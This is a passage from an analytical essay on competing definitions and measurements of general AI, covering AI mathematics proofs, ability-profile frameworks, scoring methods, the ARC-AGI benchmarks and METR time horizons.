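This adapts an old argument, but human mathematicians do that too, so calling it recombination no longer identifies a weakness specific to machines. Critics also cannot easily say that AI solved only the famous problems that happened to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, points out that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the result to watch for.

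Marcus called the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis "truly, genuinely amazing", but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), he stresses how much Alpöge guided the work. He is right about this proof, but expert guidance can't explain all of the year's AI results in mathematics. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) says that people without special expertise can increasingly often get solutions to open problems from AI.

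Marcus's other argument is stronger. Alpöge and Claude used Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and mathlib, a Lean library of over two million lines of mathematics. Biology and business have nothing comparable. Tao likewise attributes AI's success in mathematics to proofs being objectively checkable, needing no real-world experiments, and having a huge digital literature to learn from. He says AI does much worse on tasks that are subjective, depend on the real world, or have little data.

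Checking also matters for reliability. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, as of 20 November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, but several without one had been withdrawn. A model advising a family on whether to sell its farm has no equivalent of Lean to catch its mistakes. Yudkowsky expects the methods to generalise to anything that can definitely be tested. He and Marcus agree that checkability matters but differ on how far the methods will spread beyond mathematics.

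Marcus also compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which led to little else. The comparison is less convincing, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while people use Claude models for many kinds of work. He was more cautious in October, when he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that OpenAI's system could be a real step toward AGI or have no generality at all. He said he couldn't tell which without knowing how OpenAI had trained it and how often it failed. That was a fair request, since a list of successes doesn't show how many problems the system attempted.

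Others object that nobody yet understands the Riemann proof, which runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof must give people insight. They may be right about what mathematicians want, but that doesn't make the problem any easier to solve. Moshkovitz's talk also suggests that people can understand such proofs with enough work.

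Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects us to remember the proof as the moment we realised AI had overtaken people in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. Even if he is right, concluding that AI has also overtaken people in easier kinds assumes that intelligence lies on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls this assumption the "linear model" and rejects it. The 2026 results refute the claims that AI's proofs are isolated and merely recombine known techniques. They also show that AI can sustain long reasoning in mathematics, but not that it can do so where nobody can check the answer, or that it has lasting goals of its own.

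### What each side would accept

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus measure current systems against three standards: robustness across environments, reliable generalisation to new situations, and autonomous pursuit of goals. A system could demonstrate all three by its behaviour. The essay doesn't specify how much would be enough, although Marcus has named ten specific tasks in a bet with Brundage. If a system met all three standards, the authors would have to give up their empirical claim, but they could still say that its behaviour came from the wrong kind of process. Vannacci's condition is stricter, because probably no observation of a computer could meet it.

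Chen and colleagues infer understanding because they think it best explains what LLMs do, so evidence for a better explanation should change their minds. Pfungst found such evidence about Clever Hans. A comparable test for an AI might give it several weeks of unfamiliar work in a dozen fields, with no expert to guide it and no software to check its answers. Experts would judge the results without knowing which were the machine's, and the testers would vary details that shouldn't matter. If the AI did as well as competent professionals throughout, it would be very hard to argue that it can't handle novelty. If its work got much worse whenever those details changed, understanding would no longer be the best explanation of its earlier successes.

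## The view that general AI is a profile of abilities that can be scored

An AI tested against professionals in a dozen fields might match them in nine and do badly in the other three. Anyone who wanted a yes-or-no answer about whether it was general AI would have to decide how much the three failures matter. Some researchers would rather report all twelve results and compare each with what people can do. They think of general AI as a profile of abilities, and of progress as improvement in the weak ones.

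### Levels of AGI

*Position*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, proposed "Levels of AGI", a grid that sorts AI systems by the range of tasks they can do and how well they do them. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance runs from Level 0, software without AI, to Level 5. An "Emerging" system (Level 1) equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" system (Level 2) reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system (Level 3) the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system (Level 4) the 99th. A "Superhuman" system (Level 5) outperforms everyone.

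The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English, so "Competent" is a higher standard than matching the average adult.

Deep Blue counts as an Exceptional narrow system, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a Superhuman one. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 at "Emerging AGI". These chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple code, but Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. No public system had reached Competent AGI, the level they thought best matched most existing definitions, though they thought the definition in OpenAI's charter was closer to Exceptional AGI.

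Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called much the same chatbots AGI that year. Their claim partly fits the grid, since Emerging AGI is a kind of AGI. But Morris and colleagues hold that generality without reliable performance is not enough, so a model that can attempt any calculation but often gets it wrong still needs to improve a great deal.

Their paper did not include the tasks that would determine a system's level. It also did not set the share of tasks a system must pass, but said it would probably be very high and below 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too. Showing that a system has reached a level requires a broad collection of tasks that testers keep adding to. It is easier to show that a system has not reached a level, because that requires only some tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

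### Ten abilities, ten points each

Two years later, Hendrycks and colleagues specified such a collection, taking ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at repeating strings of digits also tend to be good at rearranging them, psychologists attribute both skills to one ability, working memory. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory. Kevin McGrew, one of its leading developers, co-wrote the definition, as did Gary Marcus. Marcus thinks current systems have serious gaps, so a standard that demands ten separate abilities may suit him.

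The tests look simple. To check whether a system can reason about other minds, a grader might ask whether Mary, who picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket, is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. Another test is a card-sorting game in which the player must work out an unstated rule from feedback on each move. To test memory storage, the grader asks for an address mentioned earlier in the day. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of prescribing a fixed set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time. But two graders may then reach different totals for the same system.

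Each ability is worth ten points, and they scored two OpenAI models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
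| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

This profile is jagged, with abilities at or above human level in some areas and far below it in others. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Of those points, 17 came from reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, and 10 came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. GPT-5 gained none in speed or in either kind of long-term memory. It was marked down on retrieval because it often made up facts.

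Hendrycks and colleagues warn that users may not notice such gaps, because a model can use a strong ability to make up for a weak one, which they call a "capability contortion". For example, a model that can't store new memories can reread a whole project at the start of every session, if its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) is large enough. This takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience.

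Both models are now old. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two, and no later scores on this scale seem to have appeared. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) still used GPT-5's scores to represent the frontier in September 2026, the month Astra came out. Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, so a newer model would probably do better at the card-sorting game, on which GPT-5 scored zero. GPT-5's overall score of 57% is therefore a poor measure of how far AI had come by the end of 2026.

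The year's advances in mathematics would not have raised the score, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025. The scale stops at what a very capable educated adult can do, so a model that proves the Riemann hypothesis would get the same ten points as one that can do calculus. This limit is reasonable for a definition of human-level AI, but it means the total can stay the same even when AI makes major progress beyond that level.

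Other researchers have profiled newer models on different scales. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for a group of systems. Two Gemini 3 models from Google did best overall. The systems were strongest in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning actions, reasoning about means to an end, and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when they are out of sight). They differed in overall level but had largely the same strengths and weaknesses, so newer models still had jagged profiles in 2026.

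### How to add up an uneven profile

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the ten scores as Hendrycks and colleagues do. An average allows strength in one ability to make up for weakness in another, but a mind with no memory can't make up for it by being good at algebra. Fourati therefore uses the generalised mean, a formula with an adjustable exponent *p*. For ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, it is

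$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_{10}^p}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

One raises each score to the power *p*, averages the results, and takes the *p*-th root of that average. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. The lower *p* is, the more the weakest scores pull down the result. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, so the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) takes its place. As *p* falls further below zero, the result approaches the lowest score.

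A system with nine scores of 80 and one of 0 has an ordinary average of 72. For *p* = 0.5, the square roots of its scores (nine of 8.94 and one of 0) average 8.05, and squaring that gives about 65. For *p* = 0.1, the result is only 28. At *p* = 0, it is 0 because the calculation multiplies the scores together, and it remains 0 for every negative exponent. The table compares this system with one whose weakest score is 10 and with one that scores 72 in everything.

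| Exponent | Nine 80s and a 0 | Nine 80s and a 10 | Ten 72s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 70 | 72 |
| 0 | 0 | 65 | 72 |
| −1 | 0 | 47 | 72 |

Raising the weakest score from 0 to 10 adds one point to the ordinary average and 65 to the geometric mean.

Fourati averages the results for all exponents from −1 to 1. On this coherence-based measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. GPT-5 is still well ahead of GPT-4, but its score is much further from AGI than the ordinary average of 58% that Fourati starts from. That average apparently comes from an earlier version of the definition.

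The overall measure of 24% depends heavily on how the calculation treats GPT-5's zero for memory storage. That zero should make the geometric mean 0, but Fourati reports 16% because the calculation replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth of full marks. With a floor of 1%, the geometric mean would be 39% and the overall measure would be about 36%. With a true zero, the overall measure would be about 22%. The tests are too coarse to detect whether GPT-5's memory storage is nothing or almost nothing.

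Fourati also argues that 24% fits GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of ARC Prize's test, better than 58% does. Two settings of the model scored about 10% and 18% on it. This is weak support because the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of human abilities matched are different quantities, and easier puzzles would have raised the puzzle score.

The dispute over the exponent also doesn't affect which systems count as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100%, and whatever the exponent, only a system with full marks in all ten abilities gets that score. The exponent changes only how far from AGI other systems seem. Hendrycks and colleagues also concede that their total "could be misleading" and recommend publishing the whole profile with it.

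Both approaches would penalize a deaf mathematician. She might score close to zero for auditory processing, which would keep her below 100% on the original scale and pull her geometric mean far down, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring an AI to do most tasks, not all. Losing the ability to form new memories would affect almost any job, whereas a poor ear for music affects few. A good total would therefore depend on how much other abilities rely on the missing one, which neither equal weights nor a lower exponent captures.

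The score also depends on which abilities are included. Jolakoski and colleagues combine the GPT-5 scores into a single ratio of machine to human ability, which comes to 0.54. Leaving out the two kinds of long-term memory raises it to 0.72. Someone who thinks AI systems don't need human-style memory could therefore judge the same model to be much closer to human level.

### DeepMind's comparison with real people

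In the 2026 Google DeepMind framework, Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties but give no total score. They regard eight as building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list omits speed because speed also depends on hardware, but the researchers still want testers to measure it.

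Their protocol has three stages. Testers first give a system many tasks for each faculty, varied in format and difficulty. The tasks should be private, and an independent party should check them and the results. They then give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults. Finally, they work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty, and how uncertain each estimate is.

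The human sample is an improvement because it shows how well people perform and how much they vary. Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare machines with an ideal educated adult who has mastered every ability on the list, and few people would score 100%.

But Burnell and colleagues set a stricter standard than they seem to realise. They say that a system below the human median in even one faculty has significant weaknesses, and that one above the median in all ten can match at least half of the sample. Most people are below the median in something. If the ten faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is higher, but it is surely far below half. A system above the median in all ten would be a much better all-rounder than a typical person.

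So far the framework is a plan. The paper shows profiles only for hypothetical systems, because many of the faculties don't yet have good tests. Burnell and colleagues announced the framework in March 2026 and launched a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of five of its ten faculties, the ones with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

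### Is there one general ability behind the scores?

In psychology, "general intelligence" refers to a single factor, *g*, which Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 to explain his observation that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Such a factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences in people's test scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for a similar factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

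The method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Krakauer applied it to 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, partly because later models are better at everything. With the trend over time removed, the figure was 77%, which is still higher than in people.

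Krakauer found the rise and fall in his title by comparing models released close together. The general factor accounted for 92% of the differences among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. He thinks this is because AI companies at first all made bigger models in much the same way, and then began to specialise. For the period after September 2024, he reports 64% on four of the benchmarks and signs of a second factor, but this is based on only four models, and he says it can't be confirmed.

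Seven models per period is also a very small sample, and the fall may reflect benchmark saturation. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As scores approach the maximum, the correlations between benchmarks can weaken even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before.

Krakauer also argues that models gain some skills at the expense of others. After he subtracts the general factor, the remainders of the benchmark scores mostly correlate negatively, at −0.24 on average. But the subtraction itself produces nearly all of this negative correlation. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero. Any five quantities that always add up to zero and vary by similar amounts correlate at −0.25 on average.

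Good evidence supports his main finding that models which do better on one of these benchmarks tend to do better on the others. Ilić and Gignac, in a study of 591 models that Krakauer cites, also found a strong general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the differences in scores. They prefer to call it general achievement because it resembles what people gain from education more than it resembles the ability to reason about new problems.

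A strong general factor is compatible with a jagged profile, because the factor describes how models differ from each other and the profile describes how one model differs from people. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, so a factor analysis of the two would miss this ability, and none of Krakauer's five benchmarks tests it. All the models in a sample could improve together on everything the tests cover and still share a serious weakness in an ability they don't test.

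### Do tests for people work on machines?

The main objection to these profiles is that a test made for people may measure something else in a machine. Morris and colleagues raised this objection themselves in 2023, warning that many psychological tests may lack construct validity for computers. A vocabulary test, for instance, is a fairly good guide to how well a person reasons, partly because people learn most words by working out their meaning from context. A model that has read every dictionary could get full marks without being good at working out meaning from context.

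The categories may not fit machines either. Psychologists grouped tests into abilities by how people's scores correlate, and models' scores may correlate differently. After Krakauer removed the general factor, competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and primary-school mathematics with programming (0.53). Both figures are high, since the average should be about −0.25. Hendrycks and colleagues put both kinds of mathematics under one ability. Nineteen models are too few to redraw the list, but these correlations give some reason to doubt that it applies to machines unchanged.

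Hendrycks and colleagues do not answer a particular critic, but the closest their paper comes to a reply is its statement that humans are "the only existing example of general intelligence". This is a good reason to start with human abilities, but it doesn't show that a machine's score means the same thing as a person's. Their practical safeguards are more helpful. They test narrow abilities separately, so that a system has less chance to make up for a weak ability with a strong one, and they tell graders to rephrase questions or use similar new ones in case the system has seen the originals.

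Burnell and colleagues accept more of the objection. They think it likely that some parts of human cognition don't matter for AI, and that AI will develop abilities that people lack, so they call their list a starting point. They also want to judge what a system can do, not how it does it. If a system reliably keeps track of what happened last week, it has a good memory, whether or not the mechanism resembles a human one.

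This would matter for an assistant that writes down what it has learned each evening and rereads its notes each morning. Burnell and colleagues would credit the assistant with remembering if the note-taking is part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the note-taking a capability contortion. Yet the assistant could pass many of their memory tests, such as recalling yesterday's conversation, so their scoring may give more credit for memory than their theory supports.

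Some evidence suggests that human-style tests work on machines. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) used subtests whose questions are designed to get steadily harder. The models' accuracy fell as the questions got harder, except in factual knowledge, where scores stayed near the maximum. This would be expected if the tests measured an ability, but it would also happen if harder questions were rarer in the training data.

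A better test would be whether the scores predict anything. Psychologists trust intelligence tests largely because the results predict how people do at school and at work. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that scores on their ten faculties predict how AI systems perform. They expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long, multi-step tasks. Researchers could check this by comparing systems' planning scores with their performance on such tasks. If the scores predicted which systems fail at them, it would be reasonable to say the test measures planning, even if the systems plan in a way no person does.

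## The view that general AI means learning new skills efficiently

A profile of abilities shows what a system can do, but not how much practice it needed. A model gets the same ten points for mathematics whether it learned from one textbook or thousands. François Chollet accounts for this by defining intelligence as how efficiently a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at new tasks.

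### Buying skill

To show how developers can "buy" skill at a task they know in advance, Chollet describes a program that stores situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its move. With enough stored situations it could play very well, but it would be no better at learning a different game.

OpenAI Five beat top players of Dota 2, a team video game, after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can do well with an unfamiliar character on the first try. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win within days.

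Chollet uses the same idea to answer Pamela McCorduck's complaint that critics dismiss each new thing a computer does as "not thinking". Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using a general ability that could have been applied to something else. We can't infer that a chess program has such an ability, because its engineers may have done the thinking.

To compare a person with a machine fairly, testers would have to give both the same range of tasks, set the same standard of skill, and ensure neither starts with much more relevant knowledge. The one that needs less experience to reach the standard is then the more intelligent. Chollet therefore wanted a test that relies only on "core knowledge", which children have by about age four. For example, they know that objects still exist when hidden behind other objects, and they can count small numbers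 of things.

One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence*, a dialogue from 2024, doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. That seems right, since a retired judge who takes a month to learn to use a new phone may still have excellent judgment. Chollet himself says that his definition doesn't capture every side of intelligence and that he means it as a useful target for research.

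### Puzzles made of coloured squares

His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. In one puzzle, adapted from his paper with made-up details, the solver sees two examples, each with a "before" grid and an "after" grid. In the first example, a red shape starts four cells to the left of a blue square and ends up touching it. In the second, the red shape starts three cells above the square and again ends up touching it. The solver then gets a new "before" grid, with the red shape two cells to the right of the square, and has to draw the "after" grid.

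"Move right" and "move four cells" both fit the first example, but not the second. "Move towards the blue square until you touch it" fits both, so the red shape should move two cells to the left. The answer counts only if every cell is correct. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the rules of old puzzles shouldn't help much with new ones.

Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. AI systems stayed below 20% until 2024, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Making language models far larger in those years barely helped. Scores rose when developers let systems adapt during the test. Some teams trained their models further on the examples in each puzzle, which raised the best competition score above 50%. OpenAI's o1 and o3 instead worked through each puzzle in text before answering. By June 2026 the best models scored 98.5%.

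ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles have the same format as the old ones, but the solver often has to combine several rules or apply them in sequence. People took about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the old ones, and at least two members of the public solved each puzzle without training. In late 2025 the best commercial model scored 37.6% (ARC Prize, 2025). In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%.

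Some of this progress may come from more training data rather than more efficient learning. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report giving puzzles to Google's Gemini 3 as digits, without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching ARC's colour code. This strongly suggests that it had seen a lot of ARC material in training. A company could go further by having a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the solutions that pass a check.

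Chollet and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had done this deliberately, or how much it helped. The colour code shows only that the model was familiar with the format, as a person would be after doing a hundred of these puzzles. But in 2019 Chollet had said that a good test must not let anyone get a high score through unlimited practice material, and by 2026 neither ARC-AGI-1 nor ARC-AGI-2 clearly met that condition.

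### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize made the private ones harder and deliberately different, so that practice on the public games would help little.

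*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, lists four abilities that the games require. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern in the corner of the screen. A new player must first press keys to see what happens (exploration) and work out that the bucket's direction determines where the paint goes (modelling). She must also guess that the pattern is the target (goal-setting) and then choose the right turns and dips (planning and execution).

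In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 failed this game completely. By its sixth move it had seen one key turn the bucket and another apply paint, but it never connected the two. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes two other common failures. The models often mistook a game for one they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves following the wrong rules. Sometimes they won a level by luck and carried their mistaken theory into the next one. Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% overall, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%.

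*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, a paper from November 2026, argues that performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends more on perception than on planning. If so, the early scores partly reflect how hard it is to see a picture in a grid of numbers. ARC Prize had rejected this explanation in its own paper, pointing out that Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game rose from 0% to 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, although the grids of numbers were the same. But that harness let the model run code on earlier screens, which could have helped it see what was on them as well as remember them.

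### How people did, and how the scoring works

ARC Prize tested its human players in San Francisco, paying them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished. Its paper reports 486 participants, while its later post, *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, reports 458. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

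The foundation therefore says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true of the group but not of a typical member. On the public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and the private games are harder. Some might have succeeded with more time, since ARC Prize asked them to stop after about 20 minutes. Even so, an AI that finishes every game does much better than most of the people who took part.

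The score for each level compares the number of actions the AI used, *a*, with the human baseline, *h*:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that uses 20 scores 25% and one that uses 100 scores 1%. Because the ratio is squared, trial and error lowers the score sharply. Later levels count for more because a player can sometimes win the early ones by chance. A cap just above 100% stops one lucky shortcut from raising the whole score.

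The baseline was originally the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize changed it to the median player before Astra came out, because one person's lucky choice could set a standard that skill alone couldn't match. The median is still fairly demanding because it leaves out players who got stuck.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model doesn't lose points for thinking longer. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they tried, plus bonuses. An AI can therefore be very efficient by this measure and still use a lot of computing power. In 2019, Chollet suggested that researchers could also measure efficiency in computation, energy and risk, but the ARC-AGI-3 score does not include computation or energy.

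### From below 1% to 100%

When ARC Prize released the games, the best of the four leading models it tested scored 0.5%. In February 2026, Chollet had expected the test to last "about one year", according to a post quoted in a Hacker News discussion. He added that scores would rise fast if the big companies targeted the test directly. The test lasted about half that long. The table shows some of the 2026 scores listed in ARC Prize's *Results*.

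| Model | Month | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

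GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 scored almost the same on the puzzles but more than 90 points apart on the games. Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, solved most of the puzzles and almost none of the games. In 2026, at least, the games clearly measured something that the puzzles missed.

The list gives the higher of Astra's two results, 99.9%, which used OpenAI's own harness, so the November scores are probably of the same kind. TNW admits that it was among the outlets that compared this result with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, which used the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a large improvement in two months.

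### What the two harnesses measure

ARC Prize compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions by using its standard harness, in which a model can rely only on its own notes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, shows how well a model plays with the memory features its maker built for it. The Provider Adapter preserves Astra's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

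ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. That harness is also better for comparing companies because it gives every model the same help. But the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember what they were just thinking as they play, without having to write it down.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. With the standard harness its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, but with the Provider Adapter they were all between 96.7% and 99.9%. The adapter runs were also faster and used about half as many tokens on the games Astra solved with both setups. This suggests that Astra could work out nearly all the games, and that its main difficulty with the standard harness was keeping track of what it had worked out.

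In April, ARC Prize planned to exclude all harnesses from its official results because it worried that engineers would build their own understanding of the games into the software. The Duke harness helped Opus 4.6 a lot on one game but left it at 0% on another. This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter, because its features are useful for any long task. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

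### A prediction that failed

Before the release, ARC Prize expected people to remain more action-efficient than AI. It thought an AI might eventually finish the games, but only with many more actions than a person needs. In its report on Astra, ARC Prize said this had not happened. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that brute-force programs still waste actions, but the best models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

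This is impressive evidence by Chollet's own standard, because he made efficiency the core of his definition. However, his definition includes all of a learner's experience and prior knowledge, while the test counts only the moves within a game. The human players also had decades of experience, but none had read a large part of the internet. ARC Prize tried to make such differences irrelevant by limiting the games to core knowledge. That works only if Astra had not practised on many similar games, and the score alone can't show whether it had.

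### Do the goalposts keep moving?

Critics accuse Chollet of moving the goalposts by replacing each test once AI solves it. In the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, one poster predicted that he would say companies had gamed the new test and then release ARC-AGI-4. Another replied that making new tests had always been the plan.

The second poster is largely right. ARC Prize says it stated at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. Chollet had already written in December 2024 that we will know AGI is here when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A year later, still before the launch, ARC Prize described its "playbook" as improving its tests until no such gap is left. Chollet had suggested the change from puzzles to interaction in 2019, so even that was not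 a response to losing.

His standard also makes a low score more informative than a high one. If ordinary people can learn something quickly and an AI can't, the AI is not AGI as he defines it. But an AI that scores well may still be unable to learn other things that people pick up quickly.

ARC Prize was less careful in its publicity. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* attributes the promise in its headline to the foundation, so a reader could reasonably have expected a score of 99.9% to be the warning. When that score came, ARC Prize called it "meaningful progress towards generalization", which fits Chollet's comments about rapid improvement in the Semafor article. People who then claimed the score meant AGI had arrived went further than the test's makers, but the publicity had made this an easy mistake.

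### What would refute the view

No experiment can refute a definition of intelligence, even an unhelpful one, but the claims that Chollet and his colleagues make about AI are easier to test. In January 2026 they wrote that AI reasoning depends on how much a model knows about a domain, while human reasoning does not. Astra's success in unfamiliar games is evidence against this, unless OpenAI had trained it on many games like them. Another group of designers could check by inventing a very different kind of game and giving it to the same model without further training. If Astra still learned as fast as people do, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

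Some of the claims are harder to test. Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, says that large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, "has plateaued on true generalization". Someone defending this claim could accept all of Astra's results but credit them to later training or to reasoning during the test. Researchers could test the claim only if companies published how much each stage contributed.

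Chollet said in 2019 that nobody had established whether success on ARC predicts success at anything else, and that his hopes for the test might prove as wrong as earlier hopes about chess. An early result reported by TNW is discouraging, because Astra scored far higher than its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3 but got the same score, 61, on a broad index of AI performance from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Chollet could reply that such an index mostly measures existing skills. Researchers could test how well the models learn new ones by giving both an office program that neither has seen and measuring how much instruction each needs to use it well. If Astra needed at least as much as its predecessor, the most natural conclusion would be that ARC-AGI-3 measures skill at small games.

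Chollet's criterion for AGI sets no time limit, and failing to think of a suitable task doesn't prove that creating one is impossible. ARC Prize could make the criterion testable by saying in advance how long its designers will search for such a task before they concede that the criterion has been met.

ARC Prize is considering how to test for open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* already describes ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation. Such tests could be very useful, but ordinary people don't easily make major innovations, and they can't redesign their own brains. ARC Prize would be unfairly raising the standard for AGI if it denied that a system qualified because the system failed at something most people can't do either.

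## The view that progress is best read from measured trends

Some researchers track progress without defining a threshold for AGI. They choose one quantity, measure it the same way for each new model, and watch how fast it grows. Whether a new test unfairly raises the standard for AGI matters only to people who want to know if a system has met that standard.

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it to make sense of models that were improving very quickly but could not reliably do even a remote assistant's computer work. AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) could often do each step of a job but failed to string enough steps together. METR therefore measures a task's length by the time human experts need to complete it. A model's 50%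 time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

A scale measured in hours has no maximum, unlike a percentage score, so it can cover both a 2019 model that can do tasks that take people a few seconds and a 2026 model that can do tasks that take them days.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, 228 for most of 2026, that take people from one second to more than 20 hours. They are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone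 who remembers the earlier ones.

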